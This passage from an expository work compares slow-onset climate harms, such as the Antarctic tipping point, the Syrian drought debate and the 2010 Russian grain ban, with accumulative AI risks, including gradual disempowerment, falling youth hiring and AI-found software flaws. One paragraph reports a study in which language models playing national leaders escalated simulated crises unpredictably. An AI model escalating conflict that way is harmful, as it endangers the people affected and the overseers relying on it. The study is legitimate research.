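In the bath example, reducing the inflow always reduces the eventual damage. Some systems also have tipping points, thresholds beyond which feedbacks keep the change going. The West Antarctic ice sheet probably has one. Much of it rests on rock that lies below sea level and slopes downwards inland. Where the ice reaches the sea, it forms floating shelves that hold back the glaciers behind them. As warm seawater melts the shelves from below, the glaciers flow faster. The line where the ice begins to float then retreats inland to deeper rock, where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice flows out faster, which causes more retreat, even if the water gets no warmer.

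The part of the ice sheet vulnerable to this process holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 3.3 metres. In a 2022 review, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold at about 1.5°C of warming, with a range of 1°C to 3°C, and estimated that the collapse would take at least 500 years and more likely 2,000. So a decision could make the loss unavoidable centuries before most of it happens. The threshold estimate matches the 1.5°C target only by coincidence, and the case on climate treaties explains why a temperature target is not a physical threshold.

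Cooling the planet back to its earlier temperature would not bring the ice back. Julius Garbe and colleagues tested this in *The Hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* (2020) by very slowly warming a computer model of Antarctica and then cooling it. The West Antarctic ice sheet did not regrow to its modern extent until the temperature was at least 1°C below the pre-industrial level. Hysteresis means that the same temperature can go with a large ice sheet or a small one, depending on which existed before. It is a stronger obstacle to recovery than slow healing, because a slowly healing stock recovers once the inflow stops, while a system with hysteresis may need conditions much better than those in which the damage began.

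The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, written by 160 scientists and led by the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs have already reached their tipping point. It put the threshold at about 1.2°C of warming, within a range of 1°C to 1.5°C. The planet had already warmed by about 1.4°C, and reefs were dying on an unprecedented scale. The report also warned that the polar ice sheets are approaching their own tipping points, and that the Amazon rainforest could reach one at as little as 1.5°C if deforestation continues. The reef scientist Peter Mumby disputed the finding on corals. He agreed that reefs are in decline but pointed to evidence that some corals can adapt, and worried that people would give up on them. The dispute shows how hard it is to say that a system has tipped, even when divers and satellites can observe it.

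### Gradual disempowerment

The previous case suggested that, for AI, dependence might be the quantity that accumulates. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why dependence could turn into lasting harm. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because these institutions cannot work without people. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if it does not care about them. The influence people have from being needed is easy to overlook because, in the paper's words, "we have never seen its absence."

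AI could weaken people's influence over both the economy and the state. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and firms lose much of their reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments would raise more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. They could also automate the police and the army, whose members can now refuse orders. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power, because firms and states that keep people in charge would lose out to competitors that do not.

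The stock here is the share of society's work that no longer needs people. The drain is anything that restores people's influence, such as retraining, new political rights or laws that require human judgement. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to think the drain would become less effective as the stock grows. First, firms and students stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, so the skills become scarce before AI can fully replace them. Second, a remedy in one part of society can worsen the problem in another. For example, if a government uses AI profits to support displaced workers, they keep their incomes but become dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

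In the bath example, with an inflow of 5 and healing of 2% a year, the stock levels off at 250. If the damage also weakened the institutions that repair it, and healing fell to 1%, the stock would level off at 500. This is a much milder form of the feedback under the West Antarctic ice. If healing kept falling as the stock rose, the stock might never level off.

The process might not look like decline for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for cases where people get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the simple model they use to illustrate this, AI takes over all tasks within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the tasks they still do, and then collapse before automation is complete. Absolute disempowerment would follow if people could no longer afford land, energy or food in competition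 with AI-run businesses. Sea level moves in the direction of the harm from the beginning, but a government that watched only wages or economic growth in this model would see reassuring figures until late in the process.

### How strong is the argument?

The best historical evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as places where governments can safely ignore their citizens. But political scientists disagree about how much oil contributes to this. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined long historical records and found no tendency for growing dependence on resources to make countries more authoritarian. Michael Ross found that oil does help dictators survive, mainly since about 1980, by which time governments had taken control of the industry from foreign companies. Norway was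 a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions could survive after a state stops depending on its citizens economically, if the institutions were in place first.

Pensioners are another awkward case for the argument. They do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence in most rich democracies because they vote. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves. But that means nobody has observed the situation the argument is about, in which a state needs almost none of its citizens. The evidence from oil and pensions covers only partial versions of that situation.

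*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that both this account and Kasirzadeh's assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence, which in stock terms means that the inflow never stops. A society in serious trouble might struggle to build data centres and power stations, which would slow the process. This objection is stronger against Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which society becomes fragile, than against gradual disempowerment, in which the economy may be booming.

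Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that measurement is a problem. They suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws. They also list the location of any tipping points as an open question. Until someone collects such figures, the closest available evidence is about jobs.

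### Fewer first jobs

If firms are beginning to need people less, the effect should appear early among young workers, who have the least experience and no existing job to protect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for this effect in the records of ADP, an American payroll company, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, and compares employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

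Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by 6%. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with a task.

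The gap came from hiring, since young workers in exposed occupations lost or left their jobs less often than before. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, a post from October 2026, describes a similar pattern. Permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but departures fell too, and total employment did not clearly differ between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) gives figures from the underlying study, which covered more than 1,500 occupations. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed.

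The early stage of a slow-onset harm would look like falling hires with steady headcount. Suppose an occupation has 40,000 people with 40-year careers and hires 1,000 people a year to replace those who retire. If it cuts hiring by a fifth, it shrinks by 200 people a year, or 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary bad year. After 20 years it has 4,000 fewer people, all missing from the younger half of the workforce, which should be taking over from the older half. Hiring more trainees at that point would not add anyone with 20 years of experience for another 20 years.

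A smaller gap has opened in Sweden. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their first job* reports on records that cover the country's entire workforce. The researchers attributed the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. But within the same employer, employment of people aged 22 to 25 still fell by 6.5% in occupations exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones.

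Something other than AI was probably reducing youth hiring in France too, since hiring also fell in the occupations least exposed to AI. A general slowdown and an extra effect from AI can occur together, and the Swedish comparison is a reasonable way to separate them, because a weak economy affects all jobs at a given employer to some degree. The size of the extra effect is still uncertain, and so is whether AI causes it.

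### Attribution without a second world

Climate scientists deal with this kind of question by modelling a world without emissions. They run a climate model with only natural influences, such as volcanoes and changes in the sun, and again with greenhouse gases and other human influences added. Only the second set of runs reproduces the observed warming. Benjamin Strauss and colleagues applied the same idea to Hurricane Sandy, which flooded New York in 2012. They simulated the flood at the actual sea level and at the level expected without human-caused warming, about 10 centimetres lower. The difference accounted for roughly $8 billion of damage, or 13% of the total.

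Even this method needs care where the ground is also sinking. Parts of Jakarta have sunk by ten centimetres or more in some years, mainly because people pump water from beneath them, so sea-level rise does not cause most of the city's growing flood problem. But surveyors can measure the ground and the sea separately, then use physics to calculate their combined effect.

Economists have no trustworthy model of the 2020s without ChatGPT. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes how several prominent studies instead score each occupation's exposure to AI and check how the scores correlate with employment records. The less exposed occupations stand in for a world without ChatGPT, but imperfectly, because AI can affect them too. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a job in a care home, the exposed occupation loses a job and the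 less exposed one gains a job, so the gap grows by two jobs although nobody is out of work. In the American payroll data, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%, far less than the 19% gap might suggest. The comparison can also miss harm, because the gap would not change if AI made every kind of employer equally reluctant to hire.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Their main checks all cover workers aged 22 to 25.

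| Possible problem | What the check found |
|---|---|
| Exposed jobs need more education | Allowing for the share of graduates halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 to 9 percentage points |
| The trend began before ChatGPT | Exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic, then lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed, of which 13 only undid the earlier boom |
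| Higher interest rates reduced hiring | Allowing for this barely changes the gap |
| The payroll sample is unusual | A large national survey shows a gap of 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, against 13.2 in the payroll data |

The national survey is the most worrying of these because its gap is small enough to be chance, although its data end in 2024 and the payroll gap has grown since. The result on education is harder to interpret. Language models are best at the written knowledge that universities teach, so education may be why AI affects these jobs, and controlling for it would then remove part of the real effect. But education may equally be a proxy for something unrelated, such as the damage the pandemic did to schooling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues seem right to present their results as early indicators and to say that they have not estimated the effect of AI. The age pattern and the link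 with automation make AI a likely contributor, but the evidence does not show how much of the 19% is due to AI.

### Delay, commitment and irreversibility

AI's effects on employment will very likely lag behind its arrival. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, in which two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the following three years. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury, says that studies cannot yet determine the total effect because too little time has passed and firms have adopted AI only modestly. Widespread use is compatible with modest adoption, since a firm can use AI to draft emails long before it reorganises around it.

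But the delay in AI's effects depends on budgets, contracts and managers' habits, so it is not fixed by the technology in the way that the ocean's delay is fixed by the slow mixing of heat. Harm from AI can even come before the AI that is supposed to cause it, which cannot happen with sea-level rise. For example, a firm can stop recruiting because it expects next year's AI model to do the work. If such expectations explain some of the fall in hiring, that part of the fall might reverse quickly if they turned out to be wrong.

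The idea of commitment applies less well to AI. Past emissions will raise the sea whatever people decide next, whereas most of AI's effect on jobs still depends on future decisions by employers and governments. The missing experience of people who were never hired does look committed, but how long it lasts can partly be measured. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz followed Canadian graduates who entered the labour market in a recession and found that their earnings began about 9% lower. The loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten. A loss that halves in five years shrinks by about 13% a year. At that rate, the stock in the earlier example would fall from 100 to 92 in the first year after the inflow halved, instead of rising to 103.

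This is good evidence that damage to young workers doesn't always accumulate. But it may be too optimistic a guide to AI, because those graduates recovered by moving to better employers once the economy improved. If firms have permanently stopped offering the junior jobs where people learn, young workers may have no better jobs to move to. Retraining might help, and the case on adaptation covers how to cope with harm that is already under way.

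Irreversibility is the most important part of the template for existential risk, but it has the least evidence. Labour markets do show hysteresis, a word Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers borrowed in 1986 to describe European unemployment, which had risen in the shocks of the 1970s and early 1980s and then stayed high. One of their explanations was that people who still had jobs bargained for higher wages for themselves, which made it harder for the unemployed to find work. But unemployment did eventually fall in many European countries, over years rather than millennia.

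Kulveit and colleagues need something stronger, an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence. They argue that people could in principle take back the work they had handed to AI, but by then might lack the money, votes or bargaining power to insist on it. As with the ice sheet, returning to the earlier level of AI use would not by itself restore the earlier balance of power, but here no physical law determines how far conditions would have to improve. Data on young people's hiring cannot test the claim, because nearly all the people and institutions that could reverse the trend are still in place. A more relevant test would be to follow organisations that withdraw an AI system after a failure, and record whether they hire and train people again or wait for a better system.

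## The Syrian drought and the idea of a threat multiplier

Sea-level rise does most of its damage directly, by flooding land. Other slow changes, which security analysts call threat multipliers, do harm by making separate dangers more likely or more severe. The accumulative pathway relies on the same idea, because the main danger to a society weakened by many small harms is the next shock. Almost anything bad can look like a threat multiplier, so such claims are hard to check. The best-known attempt to check one concerns the drought that preceded Syria's civil war.

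### The generals' report

In a report on climate change and national security published by CNA (2007), an American non-profit research organisation, eleven retired generals and admirals called climate change "a threat multiplier for instability in some of the most volatile regions". The report made the phrase popular, and Sherri Goodman, who directed their work, usually gets the credit for it. In the officers' account, food production falls, disease spreads and clean water runs short, so large numbers of people move. A strong government can cope with this, but a weak one may lose control.

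The word "multiplier" implies that a drought raises the risk of conflict in proportion to the risk already present. Suppose a severe drought raises the yearly chance of civil war by half. In a stable country the chance might go from 0.2% to 0.3%, and in a fragile one from 4% to 6%. The same drought then adds twenty times as much risk in the fragile country. A government can therefore reduce the effect of a drought by fixing weaknesses unrelated to the weather.

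The generals did not think they needed proof. Their chairman, Gordon Sullivan, said that soldiers never have complete certainty, and that if they wait for it, something bad happens on the battlefield. This is a reasonable argument for preparing, but it is not evidence that climate change contributed to a particular war. Politicians soon claimed that it had. Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, recall that UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon blamed the war in Darfur partly on climate change, although later research found that no drought had immediately preceded it. By 2015 the usual example was Syria. Barack Obama said that a drought related to climate change had "helped fuel the early unrest" there.

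### Emissions and the drought

The main scientific basis for such statements was *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent and implications of the recent Syrian drought* (2015), by the climate scientist Colin Kelley and four colleagues. They compared a long record of rainfall with the rise in carbon dioxide and with climate models, and concluded that human emissions had made a three-year drought as severe as that of 2007 to 2010 two to three times more likely. They also argued that the drought had driven as many as 1.5 million people off the land, and that their arrival in the cities had contributed to the uprising of 2011.

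If human influence doubles the frequency of such droughts, half of them would not have happened without it. If it triples the frequency, the share is two-thirds. Nobody can tell whether the Syrian drought would have happened without human influence, so the result for droughts of this kind does not establish the cause of this one.

Selby and colleagues reanalysed the rainfall records and agreed that the drought was severe in the north-east. In the winter of 2007/08, the border town of Qamishli received 25% of its normal rain, and Deir ez-Zor, further south, received 12%. But most of western Syria, including Aleppo, Homs and Damascus, had more rain than usual over the three driest years, and by 2009/10 rainfall in the north-east was close to normal or above it. They also doubted the drying trend behind the calculation. The region that Kelley and colleagues studied covers parts of 15 countries,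 and only five of its 25 weather stations show a significant drying trend. The region as a whole shows no clear trend between 1931 and 1998, and most of the drying comes from the decade after that.

Kelley and colleagues replied that the recent drying lies outside the range of natural variation. Werrell and Femia (2017), whose work Selby and colleagues had also criticised, quote part of this reply in *The climate factor in Syrian instability*. It cites tree rings, which indicate that 1998 to 2012 was the driest 15-year period in the Levant for 900 years. The tree rings show that the dryness was unusual but don't identify its cause. The 15-year period also covers nearly the same years as the dry decade that Selby and colleagues treat as an anomaly, so the two sides disagree less about how dry it was than about whether the dryness was part of a trend.

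The water researcher Peter Gleick made a stronger objection. According to *The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus* (Angermayr, Anthony and colleagues, 2023), he argued that Selby and colleagues looked only at rainfall, whereas drought also depends on temperature, soil moisture and groundwater. Warming dries the soil even if rainfall does not change, so a human contribution to the drought seems plausible, but its size is much less certain than "two to three times" suggests.

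### Drought and migration

The figure of 1.5 million migrants has a weak source. Selby and colleagues traced it to a short news report that quoted one Syrian official. They suspect the official meant people affected by the drought, whom the UN estimated at 1.3 million. The most widely used estimate of migration was 40,000 to 60,000 families, or roughly 200,000 to 500,000 people. Some would have left anyway, since about 135,000 people a year were already moving from the countryside to cities between 2000 and 2005.

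Selby and colleagues set these migrants beside the other reasons why Syria's cities grew between 2003 and 2010. Their figures are rough.

| Source of change in the urban population | People |
|---|---|
| Births minus deaths | +1.5 million |
| Refugees from Iraq | +1.5 million |
| Ordinary migration from the countryside | +1 million |
| End of seasonal work in Lebanon | +200,000 |
| Emigration | −450,000 |
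| Extra migration from the north-east, 2008–09 | +200,000 to 500,000 at most |

On these figures, the extra migration accounts for 4% to 12% of urban growth, whereas Kelley and colleagues implied about half. If drought caused all of this migration, and human influence accounts for half to two-thirds of the risk of such a drought, as Kelley and colleagues estimated, then climate change would account for only about 2% to 8% of urban growth.

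Syrian farmers also faced steep rises in fuel and fertiliser prices in those years. The government removed fuel subsidies in May 2008, and the price of fuel rose by 342% overnight. A year later it removed fertiliser subsidies, and fertiliser prices rose by 200% to 450%. Most wheat in the worst-affected province was irrigated, so it depended less on rain and more on affordable fuel for pumps. Kelley and colleagues accepted that such policies had strained farming, but maintained that the drought triggered its collapse.

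Eklund, Theisen and colleagues (2022) tested the claim of a collapse with satellite images in *Societal drought vulnerability and the Syrian climate-conflict nexus*. Farmers had left many fields unplanted during the drought, but by 2010 nearly all of those fields were in use again. The news report *The role of drought in Syrian war was exaggerated* (2022) presents this as evidence that the migrants went home, but other people may have taken over the land. Angermayr and colleagues describe a later survey in which few of the farmers had moved during the worst of the drought, although many named drought as a reason for moving. So drought very probably caused some migration, but less than the popular account requires, and perhaps only for a season or two.

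### Migration and the uprising

The claim that migrants contributed to the uprising has the least evidence behind it. Kelley and colleagues quoted one displaced farmer. Christiane Fröhlich, one of Selby's co-authors, conducted 32 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan. Only one interview produced a claim that migrants from the north-east had taken part in the early protests. Other refugees recalled that the migrants around Dara'a, the southern town where the mass protests began, left as soon as the trouble started. In March 2011 local leaders there gave the government 13 demands, none of which concerned drought or migrants. The demands included political freedoms, cheaper fuel and the repeal of new laws on land sales.

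Gleick objected, fairly, that so few interviews could not settle the matter. In 2020, Konstantin Ash and Nick Obradovich used much more data, measuring population by the brightness of lights at night. Districts under climatic stress grew darker, which suggests that people left, but these districts did not have more protests. Sunni Arab districts that grew brighter between 2005 and 2010 did have more, as one would expect if newcomers had added to existing grievances. Across all districts, however, the link between brightness and protest disappeared once Ash and Obradovich controlled for other factors. Lights also cannot show where newcomers came from, and Iraqi refugees outnumbered drought migrants by at least three to one on the figures above.

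Much of the remaining argument concerned what a "contributing factor" is. Selby and colleagues distinguish four claims that writers on Syria often mix together: that drought was the final spark, the main cause, a significant cause, or a cause of unknown size. Geographical Imaginations' *Climate change and the war in the Syria* quotes the reply in which Kelley and colleagues describe climate as "one of many contributing factors" and say that nothing in the critique refutes this. Selby and colleagues answered that such a claim is "close to meaningless", because no evidence could disprove it. They seem right, since a government choosing between cutting emissions and restoring fuel subsidies needs at least a rough idea of how much each matters.

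Hendrix (2017), in *A comment on "climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited"*, was convinced by the evidence that climate change influenced the drought, but thought the case that the drought led to war was weak. He also worried that readers would take a correction about one country as proof that climate never affects conflict. Selby and colleagues replied that they expect climate change to affect conflict somewhere, and that exaggerated examples, rather than corrections, encourage disbelief.

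Morocco's experience supports the idea that a drought's effects depend on conditions in the country it hits. Angermayr and colleagues summarise Marwa Daoudy's comparison of Syria with Morocco, which supported its small farmers through drought and avoided similar consequences. Daoudy argues for dropping the term "threat multiplier" because decisions by the elite created the insecurity. But a threat multiplier would also have little effect where the existing threat was small, so the comparison fits both views.

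### The judgement of eleven experts

A single war is a poor test of a general claim. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) looked for areas of agreement among 11 leading researchers on climate and conflict. The group included some who had disagreed with each other most fiercely, according to participants writing on New Security Beat. Each researcher gave an interview of six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days.

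In Mach and colleagues' study, the experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. "Influenced" covers any change in the likelihood or severity of a conflict, so the range is not the share of civil wars that climate caused. On average, the experts thought climate had substantially increased the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They put the average probability of a substantial increase at 13% in a world 2°C warmer than before industrialisation and 26% in one 4°C warmer. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%.

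Mike Hulme, another of Selby's co-authors, welcomed the exercise but identified a problem in its wording. "Climate" included ordinary droughts and natural cycles such as El Niño as well as human-caused warming. Hulme points out in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* that the answers therefore do not show how much conflict is due to greenhouse gases. Natural bad weather could account for most of the 5%.

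The experts also ranked 16 causes of conflict and judged four to be especially influential: poverty, weak states, inequality between groups, and a recent history of violence. Climate ranked low, and the experts were more uncertain about it than about any other cause. They thought climate had relatively little effect on those four causes. It had more effect on economic shocks and on societies that depend on natural resources, but these matter less for conflict overall.

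The effect of a threat multiplier depends on how much it worsens each cause of war and how much of the total risk that cause accounts for. Suppose one cause accounts for 40% of the risk of war and climate change makes it 5% worse, while another accounts for 4% and climate change makes it 30% worse. Climate change then adds 2% to the total risk through the first cause and 1.2% through the second, although its effect on the second cause is six times as strong. Someone who measured only the effect of climate change on each cause would wrongly conclude that the second adds more to the risk.

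### When every link needs evidence

The experts agreed that climate affects conflict but had low confidence in how it does so. These views are compatible because researchers can compare weather and violence across many countries and years and find a pattern without understanding each step, much as doctors linked smoking to lung cancer before they could explain the mechanism. An explanation of a single war can't rely on such a pattern, so it needs evidence for every causal link, and each uncertain link makes the whole explanation less likely. If three links each have an independent 70% chance of being real, the chance that all three are real is about 34%.

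*Bridging Research and Policy on Climate Change and Conflict* reports a similar recommendation from the political scientist Joshua Busby. He wants researchers to study intermediate steps such as food prices, migration and institutions instead of continuing to argue about whether climate and conflict are directly connected. Such research would be useful to policymakers because they can usually intervene only at a particular step.

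Kemp and colleagues suggest that climate change could set off international conflict or worsen the spread of disease, and that these could be "potent extreme threat multipliers". The experts' estimates cover only armed conflict within countries, and data on past civil wars cannot show how often such conflicts grow into a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Claims about existential risk from AI have the same problem, and there is much less history to draw on.

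### AI as an existential risk factor

Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without necessarily causing one itself. His main example is war between great powers, which could lead countries to build new weapons and stop cooperating on other dangers. He suggests measuring a factor by how much the total risk would fall if the factor were as small as possible.

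Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen applied this idea to AI in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They hypothesize that AI can make familiar dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics more likely, even if nobody ever builds a system with general human-level abilities. They argue that competition over military AI could raise tension between states, while AI surveillance could strengthen governments against their citizens. Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, could spread falsehoods and deepen political divisions, and a society that cannot agree on the facts would respond badly to a pandemic or to climate change. They did not estimate how strong any of these effects is.

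Later experiments have tested individual links. In a study reported in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed thousands of Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by an algorithm. After three months around the 2020 American election, the users' political polarisation had not measurably changed. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change in 2025, moving hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,200 X users for ten days. Users' feelings about the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when they saw less hostility.

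These results are compatible, because a chronological feed still contains hostile posts. They suggest that an algorithm can affect polarisation, but that switching it off does not reliably reduce it. They do not show whether a two-point shift lasts, or whether it makes a country handle a pandemic worse. On the military side, in 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as national leaders in simulated crises. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. But those models are long out of date, and real leaders have advisers and rivals who can object.

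The evidence on AI therefore has the same gap as the argument that climate change contributed to the Syrian war. Researchers have measured the step closest to the technology but mostly assume the later steps that lead to catastrophe.

### Software flaws in 2026

Cybersecurity has better data because firms and governments keep public lists of vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers can use. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that these lists had gained more than 100,000 entries since January, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

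At that rate, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones, and the 2025 total of under 50,000 would include fewer than 700. The number of exploited flaws therefore at least doubled with six weeks of 2026 still to go, so on the face of it, AI doubled an existing threat.

But somebody can now usually repair a recorded flaw. Most of these flaws were in the software before anyone used AI to look for them, and attackers might have found some of them first. A drought does not help farmers irrigate, but AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maintainers. The same number of new entries could therefore mean that software is becoming more dangerous or safer.

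The danger depends largely on how quickly flaws are repaired. Suppose attackers exploit 700 flaws a year and each stays open for 60 days. About 115 are then open at any time (700 × 60 ÷ 365). If attackers exploit 1,400 a year and repair still takes 60 days, the number open rises to 230. If repair takes only 30 days, the number stays at 115, and the danger at any given moment is no greater than before.

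Evidence on repair is mixed. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% were marked as fixed. Some of the others may have been recent reports, or maintainers may have fixed them without anyone updating the list. Even so, volunteers who maintain free software seem unable to keep pace as Microsoft can.

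Severity varies even more than repair time. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a single flaw in Windows and disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A year with 700 exploited flaws that included another WannaCry could easily be worse than a year with 1,400 minor ones. A count of exploited flaws doesn't measure their severity, just as a count of dry months doesn't show which ones fell in the growing season.

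The 1.4% is also uncertain. Attackers may not exploit a flaw until months after it enters the record, so the share for late 2026 could still rise. The lists also leave out flaws that attackers have found, kept secret and used. If AI helps them find more of these, the danger could grow without any change in the published figures. It is also unclear from the doubling whether attackers are using flaws that AI found or using AI to exploit flaws that people found.

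To test the next link, researchers would need to know how many hours hospitals, banks and power companies lost to attacks in 2025 and 2026, and how often one failure caused others. If the lost hours doubled along with the exploited flaws, AI would look like a multiplier of this danger, although researchers would still have to rule out other causes. If the lost hours stayed level, faster repair or better backups probably offset the increase in exploited flaws.

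## The 2010 Russian heatwave and the spread of shocks

A threat multiplier makes an existing danger worse. In a risk cascade, one harmful impact sets off linked risks, sometimes thousands of kilometres away. The accumulative pathway needs a cascade at the end, because a weakened society has to fail in one sector after another before it collapses. One of the best-documented climate cascades began in western Russia in the summer of 2010 and, by some accounts, contributed to the fall of the Tunisian and Egyptian governments in early 2011.

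### From the heatwave to the harvest

In July 2010 a high-pressure system settled over western Russia and kept rain away for weeks. The heat dried the soil, and the air then got even hotter because less water was evaporating from the ground to cool it. According to *GHWR, a multi-method global heatwave and warm-spell record and toolbox*, the dry soil alone made a severe heatwave six times as likely, and the heatwave killed some 56,000 people. A lower figure that also circulates, about 11,000 deaths, comes from a study of Moscow.

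Climate scientists at first seemed to disagree about the role of global warming in the heatwave. Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated an 80% chance that Moscow's record July would not have happened without warming, while Randall Dole and colleagues concluded that the heatwave's intensity was mainly natural. In 2012 Friederike Otto and colleagues showed that both could be right, because warming had added only a little to the temperature but had made heat this extreme about three times as likely.

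The evidence on the harvest is strong. *Agricultural and food security impacts from the 2010 Russia flash drought* (Hunt, Femia and colleagues, 2021) combined satellite data and a soil-moisture model with harvest records from 29 Russian regions. The drought set in as the winter wheat was flowering, when lack of water does the most damage, and deepened as the spring wheat flowered. Losses were heaviest where the drought was worst. Spring wheat production fell by 92% in Saratov, while winter wheat production fell by only 10% in Rostov, further south. Hunt and colleagues think most of the winter crop would have survived if the drought had begun six weeks later.

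Russia harvested 41.5 million tonnes of wheat in 2010, 34% less than the average of the previous two harvests, which were unusually good. *Recent Weather Extremes and Impacts on Agricultural Production and Vector-Borne Disease Outbreak* puts the 2010 crop only about 14% below the average for 2000 to 2011.

### The export ban and the world price

On 5 August the Russian government announced a ban on grain exports, to start ten days later. PBS's *Russia Wheat Export Ban Pushes Prices Near 2-Year High* (2010) quotes Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, as saying the ban was meant to hold down food prices at home, save the country's cattle and build up reserves. The government first set the ban to end in December, then extended it to June 2011.

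The price of wheat more than doubled, from $149 a tonne in June 2010 to $318 the following February, even though the world was not short of wheat. Between June and August, the US Department of Agriculture cut its forecast of the season's world supply by 2.5%, from 861.4 to 839.8 million tonnes. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization still expected the third-largest cereal harvest ever.

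Part of this rise is normal for a staple food, because people keep buying bread when it gets more expensive and farmers cannot grow more wheat until the next season. If a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by only 1%, the price has to rise by 25% to cut consumption by 2.5%. Most of the 113% rise therefore needs another explanation. Bad weather in Canada, Australia and later China accounts for some of it, and the Russian ban probably accounts for some more.

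The ban could raise prices in several ways. Russian traders expected it and held grain back before it began. It also released exporters from their contracts, and Climate Diplomacy's *Droughts and the Grain Export Ban in Russia* explains that they could then resell the same grain at higher prices. Foreign customers had to find other suppliers at short notice and learned that a supplier might cut them off again. Oxfam's *The impact of Russia's 2010 grain export ban* (2011) concluded that the ban raised grain prices internationally without bringing food prices down in Russia. However, Russian food prices might have risen even further without the ban.

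The size of the ban's effect is uncertain. The world price had already risen by about 20% in July. Future Agricultures' *Will wheat prices spike again?* noted that Chicago wheat futures jumped at the announcement but fell by $50 a tonne within days, roughly to their earlier level. Russia had exported about 18 million tonnes of wheat in the previous season and then lost over 20 million tonnes of its harvest, so it would have had little to sell abroad even without the ban. The ban therefore seems to have amplified the shock without causing most of the price rise.

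### Bread prices and the Arab uprisings

Egypt bought about half of its imported wheat from Russia. Climate Diplomacy reports that Egypt paid $183 a tonne before the ban and about $280 afterwards to French and American suppliers, an increase of 53%. A former Egyptian trade minister put the extra cost in 2010 at $697 million. That estimate looks too high, because at an extra $97 a tonne it would cover 7.2 million tonnes, more than Egypt normally bought from Russia in a year.

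The effect on bread is harder to establish. Hunt and colleagues report that bread prices rose by 300% in parts of Egypt by early 2011. More expensive wheat cannot explain this by itself. Even if wheat were the entire cost of a loaf, doubling its price would raise the price of bread by only 100%. Most poor Egyptians also ate subsidised bread, whose price the government had fixed for two decades, so much of the extra cost fell on the state budget. The 300% figure comes from earlier work by Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell, two of Hunt's co-authors, who defended the climate explanation of the Syrian war.

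Mozambique is a clearer case. Riots broke out there in September 2010 after the government raised the price of bread by 30%. Several people died, and the government reversed the increase within a week. Even there, a falling currency had also made imported wheat more expensive.

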